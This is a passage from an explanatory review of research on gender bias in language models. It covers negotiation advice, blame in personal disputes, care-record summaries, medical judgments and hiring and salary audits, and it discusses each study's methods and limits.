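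The scores combine several kinds of group, so they don't measure how well models handle gender in particular. Half of the question sets also depend on value judgments, such as whether a stereotype harms one group more than another, so people may reject the answers marked as correct. The factual questions are harder to dispute. A model should be able to report that most nurses are women without concluding anything about what a particular nurse wants.

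### Whether to warn women about backlash

Negotiation is a harder case, because people may react differently to a woman who asks for more than to a man who does. Bowles, Babcock and Lai (2007) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Social Incentives for Gender Differences in the Propensity to Initiate Negotiations*. In the second, adults read an interview with a candidate for a management post, who either accepted the pay offer or asked for more. Asking made readers less willing to work with the candidate, and this effect was more than 5.5 times as large for women as for men. The ratio is unstable because the effect for men was close to zero, but the penalty for women was clear, and it was similar whether the candidate asked simply or assertively.

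The evaluator's gender made no clear difference in the first two experiments. In the third, which used video, male evaluators penalised women more than men for asking, while female evaluators penalised everyone who asked. A woman preparing to negotiate might want to know these results, and a model that ignored her gender would have no basis for mentioning them.

However, the findings are nearly two decades old, and beliefs about women and negotiation can go out of date. Bowles and colleagues cite a survey of graduating students in which 7% of women and 57% of men had tried to negotiate their offers. Kray, Kennedy and Lee (2024) found that women now ask as much as men but don't get as much. In their survey of graduating business students, 54% of women and 44% of men had negotiated, according to HR Brew's *Women are more likely to negotiate than men* (2023). The surveys covered different students,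 so comparing them doesn't show how much behaviour has changed. But a model trained on older articles could easily generate text telling women that they don't negotiate.

Newer experiments also give less reason to expect a penalty everywhere. Alamaa and Säve-Söderbergh (2025), in *Do Women Ask for Less and Give-In More Than Men*, had 768 people in Italy negotiate pay for a short laboratory job. Women asked for slightly less, but the gap was no different when the two sides knew each other's gender. No careers were at stake, so the result doesn't rule out backlash at work.

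A warning could also do harm. *Explaining gender differences in negotiation* (2026) replicated an influential experiment and found that women more readily expected others to judge them negatively and asked for lower salaries as a result. A chatbot that strengthened this expectation could lead a woman to ask for less even if her employer would not have penalised her. Encouragement may be more useful. In *Pushing the Envelope*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) ran field experiments with more than 3,100 American job seekers in technology and found that simple encouragement increased both attempts to negotiate and gains in pay.

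How the model uses the evidence also matters. In *Paternalistic Discrimination*, Buchmann, Meyer and Sullivan (2024) use the term for treating a group differently to protect its members, even against their will. A model would be doing this if it lowered Emma's salary target to spare her a backlash. If it gives her the same target as Daniel and mentions the risk, she can decide for herself.

### A test for when gender is relevant

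One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the user's gender would still change the answer if the model already knew what the user wants and the relevant facts about their life. If it would, gender is relevant. If not, the model was using gender in place of information it could have asked for.

| The user asks | Would gender still matter? | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which job terms should I negotiate? | No, once it knows the user's priorities | Ask about them, or give everyone the same list |
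| Who should stay with our sick child? | No, once it knows both parents' commitments | Ask about both working days |
| Is this medicine safe for me? | Sometimes, and a possible pregnancy may matter more | Ask about the medical facts that affect the answer |
| Does the American draft apply to me? | Yes, because the law distinguishes by sex | Explain the rule |
| How might my manager react if I ask for more? | Possibly, because managers may treat women and men differently | Keep the salary target the same and explain the mixed evidence |

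When a model does use gender, its answer should make that clear. Emma can then object that the research is old or that her manager isn't like that, which she couldn't do if the model lowered the figure without her knowledge.

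## How models judge women and men in the same conflict

When someone asks a chatbot whether they were wrong to read their partner's messages, their gender should rarely change the answer, because they have already said what they did. In most tests, gender does change some answers, usually in women's favour. The size of the effect varies widely, and a few models show none.

### Who is right in a married couple's dispute

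Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, tested thirteen models that newer ones have since replaced. They wrote 29 short disputes between spouses. In one, the first spouse wants to send the children to private school and the second prefers public school. They named the spouses from lists of women's, men's and gender-neutral names, such as Emma, Jack and Robin, and told the model to choose who was right.

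Some models tend to pick whichever person the text names first, so each pair of names appeared in both orders. Choosing the first spouse counted as −1 and choosing the second as +1. The bias towards women over men is

$$B = S_{M,W} - S_{W,M}$$

where $S_{M,W}$ is the average when the man comes first and $S_{W,M}$ the average when the woman does. A model that always chose the second spouse would average 1 in both orders and score 0. A model that always chose the woman would score 1 − (−1) = 2. The share of disputes in which a model sided with the woman is therefore (B + 2) / 4. GPT-4o's score of 0.386 means that it chose her about 60% of the time. The share was 55% for Llama 2 70B and 82% for text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model.

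All thirteen models favoured women over men, with people who had neutral names in between. In sixteen of the disputes, one spouse had a traditionally male role, for example insisting that the other stay at home with the children. The models tended to side with the spouse in the traditionally female role, even when that spouse had a man's name. Some of their answers may therefore be a response to the demand rather than to the gender of the spouse who made it.

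Levy and colleagues conclude that safety training reduces the bias, because GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it than two earlier OpenAI models. The pattern is less clear across all thirteen models. Four without reported safety training had overall bias scores between 0.29 and 0.42, while three with it scored between 0.57 and 0.62.

Forcing a model to choose between spouses also limits what the test can show, since siding with a wife means siding against her husband. To learn how a model judges someone's conduct, researchers have to ask about one person at a time.

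### The same misconduct by a man and by a woman

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which someone describes their own bad behaviour and usually asks for an opinion. Language models wrote the scenarios without gender, and other models discarded any that contained hints of it. The researchers then made two gendered versions of each scenario and gave both to every model tested.

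In one scenario, the narrator keeps bees with a partner. The narrator has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, told the partner to trust their vision, and now asks whether this was reasonable. The scenario has two versions, which are identical except that one begins "I am a woman" and mentions "my boyfriend", while the other begins "I am a man" and mentions "my girlfriend".

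Gemini 3 Pro scored every reply on six features. The table gives GPT-5.4's average scores for intimate conflicts, like the one about the bees, and for public ones with coworkers or strangers.

| Feature of GPT-5.4's reply | Intimate, man | Intimate, woman | Public, man | Public, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive words | 4.98 | 3.84 | 3.99 | 3.12 |
| Sympathetic or explanatory words | 1.20 | 1.98 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
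| Seriousness (1 to 5) | 3.07 | 2.66 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Share of reply showing empathy with the narrator | 9.6% | 15.5% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Share of reply correcting or lecturing | 69.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Narrator fully to blame | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |

In intimate conflicts, all ten models were harsher to men on all six measures. On average, they put full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women, and the gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37.4 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. In public conflicts, the average gap was about 6 points. Gaps tended to be smaller when the misconduct was more serious, perhaps because serious misconduct is harder to excuse.

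The result doesn't depend on which model scores the replies. When GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini as the scorer, 97.5% of the gaps pointed the same way. Three human readers compared 200 pairs of replies without seeing the prompts, and their majority judgment agreed with the scorer 76% to 83% of the time. A phrase in a reply, such as "your girlfriend," could still have revealed the narrator's gender to any of them.

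The results for mild violence only partly fit one possible defence of the models, which is that the same act can be more dangerous when a man does it. Of the five kinds of intimate conflict, mild violence had the largest gap in seriousness but the smallest gap in full blame. Danger also seems a poor explanation for a gap over secretly listening to a partner's recordings.

The difference is much smaller in other tests. Models in a November 2026 paper assigned men 0.16 points more fault than women on a scale from 0 to 7, according to *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026).

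### Whose gender changes the verdict

GAMA-Bench's intimate prompts change both people's genders at once, so a man who misspends the bees' money wrongs a woman, and a woman who misspends it wrongs a man. A harsher reply to the man could therefore come from harshness towards men, protectiveness towards women, or both.

The public prompts mostly avoid this problem by not stating the other person's gender, so the narrator's gender seems to matter on its own. But models may assume a gender for the other person. In one public scenario, the narrator says that a coworker stood too close and offers not to report it if the coworker takes the whole weekend shift. A model could easily assume the coworker is a man when the narrator is a woman.

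For *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026), Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite each dispute in four versions, one for each combination of the narrator's and the other person's gender. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault.

In one dispute, a man refused to move near his partner's university because the degree seemed unlikely to justify the rent and debt. All four models excused him when the partner was his boyfriend, but three of them blamed him when the partner was his girlfriend.

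| Model | Verdicts that changed with gender | Changes that favoured women | Odds of blame when the narrator is a woman | Odds of blame when the other person is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.3% | 64% | × 0.74 | × 3.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.7% | 73% | × 0.65 | × 9.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.2% | 73% | × 0.48 | × 8.1 |
| Qwen-32B | 19.1% | 64% | × 0.91 | × 2.7 |

The models were more lenient to a woman who asked about her own conduct, but the other person's gender made more difference. The multipliers in the last column matter most in close cases. Multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises a 5% chance of blaming the narrator to about 33%, but raises a 0.1% chance to only about 0.9%. Since most disputes weren't close, changes in women's favour outnumbered changes against them by only 1.7% to 5.2% of all comparisons.

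These results suggest that much of GAMA-Bench's intimate gap comes from the partner's gender. Sharma and colleagues' four models judge a man who wrongs a woman differently from a woman who wrongs a man, and the wronged person's gender accounts for 74% to 92% of that difference. These percentages are calculated on a logarithmic scale, on which the effects of the two people's genders add up. The proportion could differ in GAMA-Bench, which used other models and other conflicts.

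Changing one partner's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple, which models may judge differently. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 6,855 non-romantic disputes. The effect of the other person's gender was smaller but still clear, multiplying the odds of blame by about 2.1 to 4.2.

The researchers say this effect is consistent with protectiveness towards women. But they did not test a version in which the other person's gender was unknown, so the models may instead have given less weight to the person affected when that person was a man.

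The number of gender cues may also explain part of it. Narrators call themselves "I" and may mention their own gender once, but they repeatedly call the other person "she" or "he". In a check of 50 rewritten posts, the text conveyed the other person's intended gender in every post but the narrator's in only 92%.

*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. The study used 475 posts in which the narrator described a partner's unhealthy or abusive behaviour towards them. Grok 3 identified abuse in about 20% of the posts when the partner was a man and 16% when the partner was a woman. The narrator's gender made almost no difference, although the narrator was now the person harmed. As in the Reddit disputes, the gender of the person the narrator described mattered more.

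The exact figures may be unreliable, because two of the four sets of results for Gemini 3 are identical, which looks like an error. If the general pattern is right, models are less likely to recognise abuse when a woman abuses her boyfriend than when a man abuses his girlfriend.

### What size, post-training and longer reasoning change

Si and colleagues tested seven small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 to see how training affects the blame a model assigns. The table shows how often the replies put full blame on the narrator. Size is in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

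| Version of Qwen3 | Intimate, man | Intimate, woman | Public, man | Public, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19.0% | 15.7% | 38.8% | 27.4% |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 15.7% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| 4 billion | 40.7% | 17.0% | 43.5% | 42.0% |
| 8 billion | 40.0% | 14.4% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| 4 billion, before post-training | 19.3% | 11.8% | 50.6% | 40.7% |
| 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 48.9% | 23.3% | 65.3% | 52.4% |
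| 4 billion, trained to reason at length | 71.5% | 33.1% | 55.5% | 48.7% |

As models got larger, the gap between women and men in full blame grew from 3 points to 26 in intimate conflicts but shrank from 11 points to zero in public ones. Si and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are more biased therefore holds for full blame only in intimate conflicts.

After post-training, the 4-billion-parameter model's gap rose from 7.5 to 25.6 points in intimate conflicts, but only from 9.9 to 12.9 in public ones. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing asymmetry, which is compatible with overcorrection. However, the untuned model's scores are harder to interpret.

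The version trained to reason at length had a wider gap between its judgments of women and men than the instruction-tuned version in intimate conflicts, but a narrower gap in public conflicts. The two versions also went through different training, so the longer reasoning itself may not have caused either change.

### Whether violence is more acceptable against a man

In Fulgu and Capraro's nuclear dilemma, GPT-4 objected more to abusing a woman than to abusing a man. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave a version of the dilemma to ten newer models in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*. Six rated abusing a man to prevent the catastrophe as more acceptable than abusing a woman. On a scale from 1 to 7, GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for a man and 1.04 for a woman, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 5.06 and 4.79. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always strongly disagreed with the violence,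 regardless of the victim's gender, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always strongly agreed.

The earlier study found little gender difference for torture, which suggested that post-training had focused on harms prominent in debates about gender equality. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit that explanation well, because it also rated torturing a man far more acceptable than torturing a woman (5.44 against 1.22). Across the ten models, however, the average gap was larger for abuse (2.13 points) than for torture (0.78).

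Models may have learned this preference from people. Bolzoni and Capraro cite experiments in which participants were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, a tendency psychologists call *moral chivalry*.

Answers about an apocalypse are also a poor guide to everyday judgments. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports the same preference in six other models, but the gaps for harassment, abuse and torture were small when nothing was at stake. If a model rates all such violence as unacceptable, its ratings can't differ much between victims.

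### When two reasonable decisions compete

*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (Liu, Yu and Liu, 2026) tests how models judge conflicts in which neither person has done anything wrong. It uses the Realistic Value Decision Benchmark, a set of 3,600 disputes written in Chinese. In each dispute, two people propose different decisions that serve different values, such as security and independence. Each dispute has five versions, which makes 18,000 samples. One version gives no gender, and the other four make the two people both men, both women, a man and a woman, or a woman and a man. The seven models tested were mostly small or older, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B.

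The *flip rate* measures how often a change of gender changes the decision a model supports:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{disputes in which the supported decision changes}}{\text{all disputes compared}}$$

Suppose two teachers disagree about a pupil who cheated. One wants to report it and the other wants to deal with it privately. A model judges 100 disputes like this twice, first with a man proposing the first decision and a woman the second, then with their genders swapped. In 92 disputes it supports the same decision both times. In seven it supports whichever decision the woman proposes, and in one it supports the man's both times. The flip rate is 8%, and seven of the eight flips favour the woman. Across all 200 answers, her proposal wins 92 + 14 = 106 times, or 53%. (These numbers are invented.)

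The real results were similar. Decisions changed in 6.4% of comparisons on average, and in 8.1% when the two people swapped genders. Between 69% and 99% of the changed decisions in those swaps favoured the woman's proposal, depending on the model. Overall, the models supported the woman's proposal 52% to 55% of the time.

Small changes in wording can change a model's decision, so a flip rate above zero doesn't prove gender bias. Even changing two men to two women altered 5.0% of decisions. The direction of the flips is better evidence, since random changes would favour women and men about equally.

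Flips were slightly more common when the two values were similar, and each model's overall ranking of values stayed much the same. Gender therefore seems to affect some close decisions without changing which values a model generally prefers.

### Why asking the model doesn't settle the question

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to label gender's influence on each decision. GPT-4o mini chose "No Influence" every time and Qwen3-Max almost every time, including for decisions that changed when the genders did. The models usually explained their choices by citing the merits of the decision or the values involved.

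A model that judges only one version of a dispute has no answer to the other version for comparison, so its label can seem reasonable whether or not gender affected the decision.

The two Llama models chose "Indirect Influence" about 90% of the time, but this doesn't make them better at detecting their own bias. To detect it, they would have to choose that label more often when gender changed the decision than when it didn't.

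Asking models about their attitudes can be similarly misleading. *Real Men are Tough* (Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues, 2026) asked five models whether they agreed with statements such as "When the going gets tough, men should get tough". The models mostly disagreed. The researchers then described a man and a woman in a difficult situation. One wanted to push on without complaint and the other wanted to rest, but the description didn't say which. When asked who was more likely to believe the statement, the models tended to choose the man, although the correct answer, "insufficient information", was an option.

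When a model guesses that a man holds a belief, it assigns him a stereotypical attitude without evidence, even if it doesn't endorse the belief. A questionnaire about the model's own views wouldn't detect this. Larger models made the guess more often, even though they endorsed the statements less.

### Whether leniency and caregiving share a stereotype

A stereotype of women as warm and in need of protection could lead models both to side with women in disputes and to assign them childcare, although these may look like opposite biases.

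The psychologists Peter Glick and Susan Fiske call the broader pattern *ambivalent sexism*. Its *hostile* form is openly negative about women, while its *benevolent* form idealises them but treats them as weaker. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) describes benevolent sexism as including the beliefs that men should protect women and that women are especially nurturing. The two forms are positively correlated, according to *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), so someone who praises women's warmth may still have contempt for their competence.

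If models have learned this combination of beliefs, it could lead them both to blame David for upsetting Laura and to expect Laura to stay home with the child. These two effects are hard to separate in the Czech custody audit. Models gave Eve more parenting time than Adam when both had the same risk factor, but they may have judged her more leniently, assumed she was the caregiver, or both.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for the hypothesis. They had their models rate the other person in a dispute on a scale from 1 to 10. When they made that person a woman, the models rated her 0.3 to 0.6 points higher on vulnerability and need for protection, and about 0.2 points lower on control over the situation.

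Some other results fit less well. Sympathy, harm and how reasonable the woman seemed predicted changes of verdict more consistently than her need for protection did. The other person's gender also had less effect in family conflicts, where one might expect a caregiver stereotype to matter most. In two of the four models, however, it had more effect in disputes about housework.

Overcorrection in post-training could produce the same leniency even in a model that doesn't stereotype women as nurturing. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how closely the woman fits the stereotype. Benevolent sexism favors women who keep to traditional roles, so leniency based on it should shrink for a woman who puts her career first or is cold towards her children. If the cause is general overcorrection, the model should be as lenient with her as with any other woman. Researchers would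 need matching versions about men, because a model might judge cold parents more harshly regardless of gender.

Researchers could also test the same models on both disputes and job negotiations. If the same stereotype affects both tasks, the models that side most strongly with women in disputes should also be the ones that rank parental leave highest for women in negotiations. The existing results can't be used to check this because Born and colleagues' negotiation audit and GAMA-Bench have no models in common.

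## Summaries, references and candidate rankings used by decision-makers

People who ask a chatbot about their salary or marriage see its answer, but a job applicant usually doesn't see the score an employer's model gives their résumé. Similarly, an older woman may never see the model-written summary of her care records that her social worker reads. Neither can correct a wrong assumption in output they haven't seen. Over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025).

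### The same care records with the gender changed

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested whether such summaries treat women and men alike, using real records from a London local authority. Social workers had written a short description of each person's needs. Rickman removed descriptions of situations that would not be comparable if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence. Rickman then used Llama 3, a model from Meta, to rewrite each remaining description for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and discarded any pair in which the two versions differed in the number or length of their sentences. The final set covered 617 people with an average age of 82.5, of whom 361 were women.

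Four models summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths, which produced 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 were new in 2024, while Google's T5 and Meta's BART dated from 2019 and were included for comparison.

Gemma summarised male and female versions of a description of an 84-year-old living alone. Its summary for the man said he had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's read: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care."

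Rickman chose this pair to illustrate a pattern. The counts across all the summaries are better evidence.

| Terms in the summaries | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

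Gemma used about 5% more physical-health terms and 8% more mental-health terms for men than for women. Both differences were statistically significant, as was the difference in physical-appearance terms. Llama 3 showed no significant difference in any category, in any single word or in tone.

Gemma also used more direct words for men. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women, and "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women. It used "despite", as in coping well despite an illness, 753 times for women and 478 for men.

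These differences arose mainly because the models left out women's problems, not because they invented problems for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the notes.

Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes", while a man's began with his needs. When a summary has a maximum length, such an opening leaves less room to describe her health. But the gender gap in tone didn't clearly depend on the length limit, so lack of space probably doesn't explain all of it.

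Gemma's summaries of women scored slightly more positive than its summaries of men on two automatic measures of tone. A more positive summary can work against a woman when the record is used to establish how much help she needs.

BART and T5 showed some differences too. BART ended one woman's summary with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the male version. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that even one such sentence in a file could influence the professional who reads it.

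Gemma's bias and Llama 3's lack of it both reappeared when Rickman repeated the test on about 400 invented case notes. Llama 3 may not do as well elsewhere, as Rickman cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

### How wording could affect care

Councils allocate care according to need, so a summary matters if it changes how great the need appears. A care manager who reads about a "complex medical history" may act sooner, or approve more hours, than one who reads that the person is independent. An in-person assessment should correct some first impressions, but Rickman thinks expecting it to correct them all would be optimistic.

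The wording of these summaries could plausibly affect care, but Rickman didn't observe any care decisions. The study also didn't compare the models' summaries with summaries written by people, so it can't show whether women would be better off without the tool.

Rickman tested small versions of Gemma (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), which newer models such as Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 have since replaced. LSE says it is also unclear which models councils use. The study therefore shows that a model available in 2024 could play down women's needs, but not that any council's system does so today.

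### A boy and a girl with the same diagnosis

Most other research on medical uses of language models also reports gender differences. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 studies that examined gender, 15 of which reported bias. This share may overstate the problem, because studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. It also combines very different tasks, from describing clinical cases to writing reference letters.

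In one comparison from *Same child, different risk*, a child-health study from August 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues asked seven chatbots whether a ten-year-old boy or girl with a diagnosed anxiety disorder had a higher risk of obesity, all else being equal. All seven chose the girl in at least two of three runs, although they could have answered that the risk was the same.

Obesity is more common in boys worldwide (9.3% of those aged 5 to 19 in 2022, compared with 6.9% of girls), so the chatbots weren't simply repeating a worldwide average. They may associate anxiety with overeating more strongly in girls, but the experiment can't show whether they do, or whether such an association would be accurate at the age of ten. The unanimous result also needs some caution because it appears in one of the paper's tables but not in its list of questions on which all the models agreed.

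A parent or doctor would normally ask about one child, not about a boy and a girl side by side. Asking a model to compare two people can produce a difference that wouldn't appear if it judged each separately, which is one reason hiring audits disagree.

### Who gets the interview

Recent models are usually slightly more likely to recommend interviewing a woman than a man. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 13 models invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs in the United States and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The candidates came in 48,048 pairs, each a woman and a man with the same education and work history. Ten models chose "yes" more often for women, by 0.18 to 5.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear difference, and only GPT-3.5 favoured men, by 1.9 points.

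Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations, because GPT-3.5 dates from 2023 and the other models are newer. But GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested, and it favoured women in another audit. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men with similar experience, education and skills. For a 2025 article in *PNAS Nexus*, the team extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. All five models gave women higher scores, according to the team's own account in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025).

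GPT-3.5 scored Black men 0.30 points lower than white men, a difference that the average for men does not show. It scored Black women 0.38 points and white women 0.22 points higher than white men.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), an audit of five models set in a Japanese context, also found higher scores for women. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored women higher than equally qualified men, although it had the largest salary gap in favour of men in Born and colleagues' negotiation audit. Llama 3.3 70B, which had the smallest salary gap in that audit, showed no significant difference.

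Even a model with no average gender gap can treat individual candidates differently. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini made different decisions about the woman and the man in about 7% of pairs, but these differences favoured women and men almost equally often. Names can also suggest age or social class, so gender may not explain all of these cases.

### When the model must choose between two people

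The largest of these hiring audits, *Who Gets the Callback?* (Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, 2025), used a different task. The researchers showed six small models 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government portal and asked, for each one, whether "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", two equally qualified candidates, should get an interview. The models saw no résumés, so the candidates differed only in their title and the order in which the prompt listed them. The researchers ran the test in both orders, and the last column of the table below averages the two results.

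| Model | Chose the woman, original order | Chose the woman, reversed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% |

Ministral chose almost entirely by position, which made it look extremely biased against women in the original order. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi write that most of the models tend to favour men, but averaged over the two orders, two models favour men, three favour women and Ministral favours neither.

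The job also affected the choice. Men were more likely to get the interview in construction and women in personal care. To separate this pattern from a model's overall preference, the researchers adjusted each model so that it chose women for half of the jobs. Even then, between 21% and 38% of the women, depending on the model, would have had to change occupations to match the distribution of the men.

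Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose the woman when a job offered flexibility, and the man when it required frequent travel or night shifts. This resembles the priorities that models gave women and men in Born and colleagues' audit. The jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women advertised about 9% less pay, while those for which Llama 3 chose women advertised about 16% more.

About 2% of the advertisements specified the candidate's gender, which many countries prohibit. The models usually chose the candidate of that gender. Llama 3.1 did so for 87% of the advertisements that asked for men and 90% of those that asked for women.

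The same version of Llama 3.1 slightly favoured women in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The two audits used jobs in different countries, so the task may not be the only reason the results differ. But when the model must choose between two otherwise identical people, it has little information except gender, while a résumé gives it experience and education to judge.

Employers can also rank résumés without asking a model for an opinion. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding models, which can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. These models favoured female names only 11% of the time, according to the University of Washington. (It doesn't follow that they favoured male names the other 89% of the time, because some comparisons may have shown no preference.)

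Embedding models don't write answers, so they may not have had the same post-training as chatbots. That could explain why their results differ from those of most recent chatbots, though the age of the models could too.

### Hired more often but offered less

The result can also change with the question, even with the same model and résumé. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) varied the candidate's name or pronouns on 120 real résumés and asked language models separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them.

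The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. On average, they were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, and nearly all rated women as better qualified. Yet all except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. The overall gap was small, under 3 cents for each dollar offered to a man.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a similar pay gap in five models' salary estimates. They turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into female and male versions with identical work history, education and skills. Each model estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1% to 2.8%.

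GPT-4o mini, one of the five, recommended women for interviews 1.85 percentage points more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. An employer using this model for both tasks might therefore interview slightly more women but offer them slightly lower pay.

As with stories about people at work, developers may have corrected one kind of answer more than the other. Training text also contains real salaries, which are lower for women on average. These audits don't test either explanation.

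### What the name adds to the wording

The female and male résumés in the study by Keita and colleagues differed in their descriptions of the candidates as well as in names and pronouns. In one pair, Emily Walker was an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", while Ryan Allen was a "technical" professional and a "technical lead". People often describe women and men this way, but because the names and descriptions changed together, it is unclear whether a model responded to the name or to the description.

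The researchers used 300 of the résumés to separate the effect of the description from that of the name, title and pronouns. They gave some versions a woman's name, title and pronouns with the masculine description, and others a man's with the feminine description. Four models then estimated salaries in both recruiter roles. The masculine description raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Where the effect of the name, title and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the total gap.

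A name can also affect a score regardless of the gender it suggests. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. For a well-qualified candidate in human resources, a version of Claude gave higher scores when the résumé had a woman's or a man's name than when it had none. A version of DeepSeek raised the score only for women's names.

The wording of a résumé matters even more when the model writes about the candidate. Keita and colleagues also asked the models for a short recommendation of each person. The recommendations used more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness for women than for men, largely because the models repeated words from the résumés. The candidate's name, title and pronouns seldom had a significant effect on these measures.

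*"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (Wan et al., 2023) documented a similar contrast in reference letters written by older models. A 2024 study of GPT-3.5, included in Omar and colleagues' review, found that letters used more agentic terms for men and communal language for women.

Those letters came from models that have since been replaced, so they are weak evidence about letters written today. The more recent recommendations suggest that a referee's own notes may be a larger source of stereotypes than the candidate's name. A manager who tells a model that Laura is "supportive" and David is "decisive" will probably get two letters that repeat the difference in more polished language.

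### When a small gap changes a decision

The effect of a gap in scores depends on how an employer uses the scores. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five. If it always did, an average advantage of 0.45 points could mean that 9 women in every 100 scored five points higher and the rest scored the same. With a cut-off of 80, the extra points would help only those who moved from 75 to 80.

An and colleagues calculated that white women were 1.4 percentage points more likely than similar white men to reach that cut-off, and Black women 1.7 points more likely, while Black men were 1.4 points less likely. About 35% of all candidates reached it.

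Ranking candidates can make a much smaller gap decisive. Suppose that five women and five men are equally qualified, and a model gives every woman a tenth of a point more. If the employer interviews the top five, all the interviews go to women. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 80, and all ten score around 85, the same tenth of a point changes nothing. (This example is invented.)

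None of these audits followed real applicants to a job offer. A recruiter may overrule even a decisive score, and the interview may matter more than the résumé. The recruiter's own preferences also affect whether a biased score makes the final decision more or less equal. A model that slightly favours women could offset a recruiter's assumption that mothers are less committed, or it could add to women's advantage if the recruiter already prefers them.

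The effect of a care summary is harder to calculate, because no cut-off turns the word "complex" into a number of hours. To measure it, researchers could randomly give care managers either Gemma's summary of the man or its summary of the woman, and compare how much care they approve. If managers approved less care for the woman, a second test could put her name on both summaries to show how much of the difference came from the wording rather than the managers' own assumptions about women.

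## Whether people carry the model's assumptions into their own decisions

The evidence on whether people adopt a model's assumptions comes from experiments, because audits can't measure it. Researchers give people different kinds of AI help and compare what they then write, believe or decide. In experiments on gender, heavily stereotyped help clearly changed what people wrote. Weaker or briefer exposure often had no detectable effect, and help that went against a stereotype sometimes had a larger effect than help that agreed with it.

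### Career plans written with a stereotyping assistant

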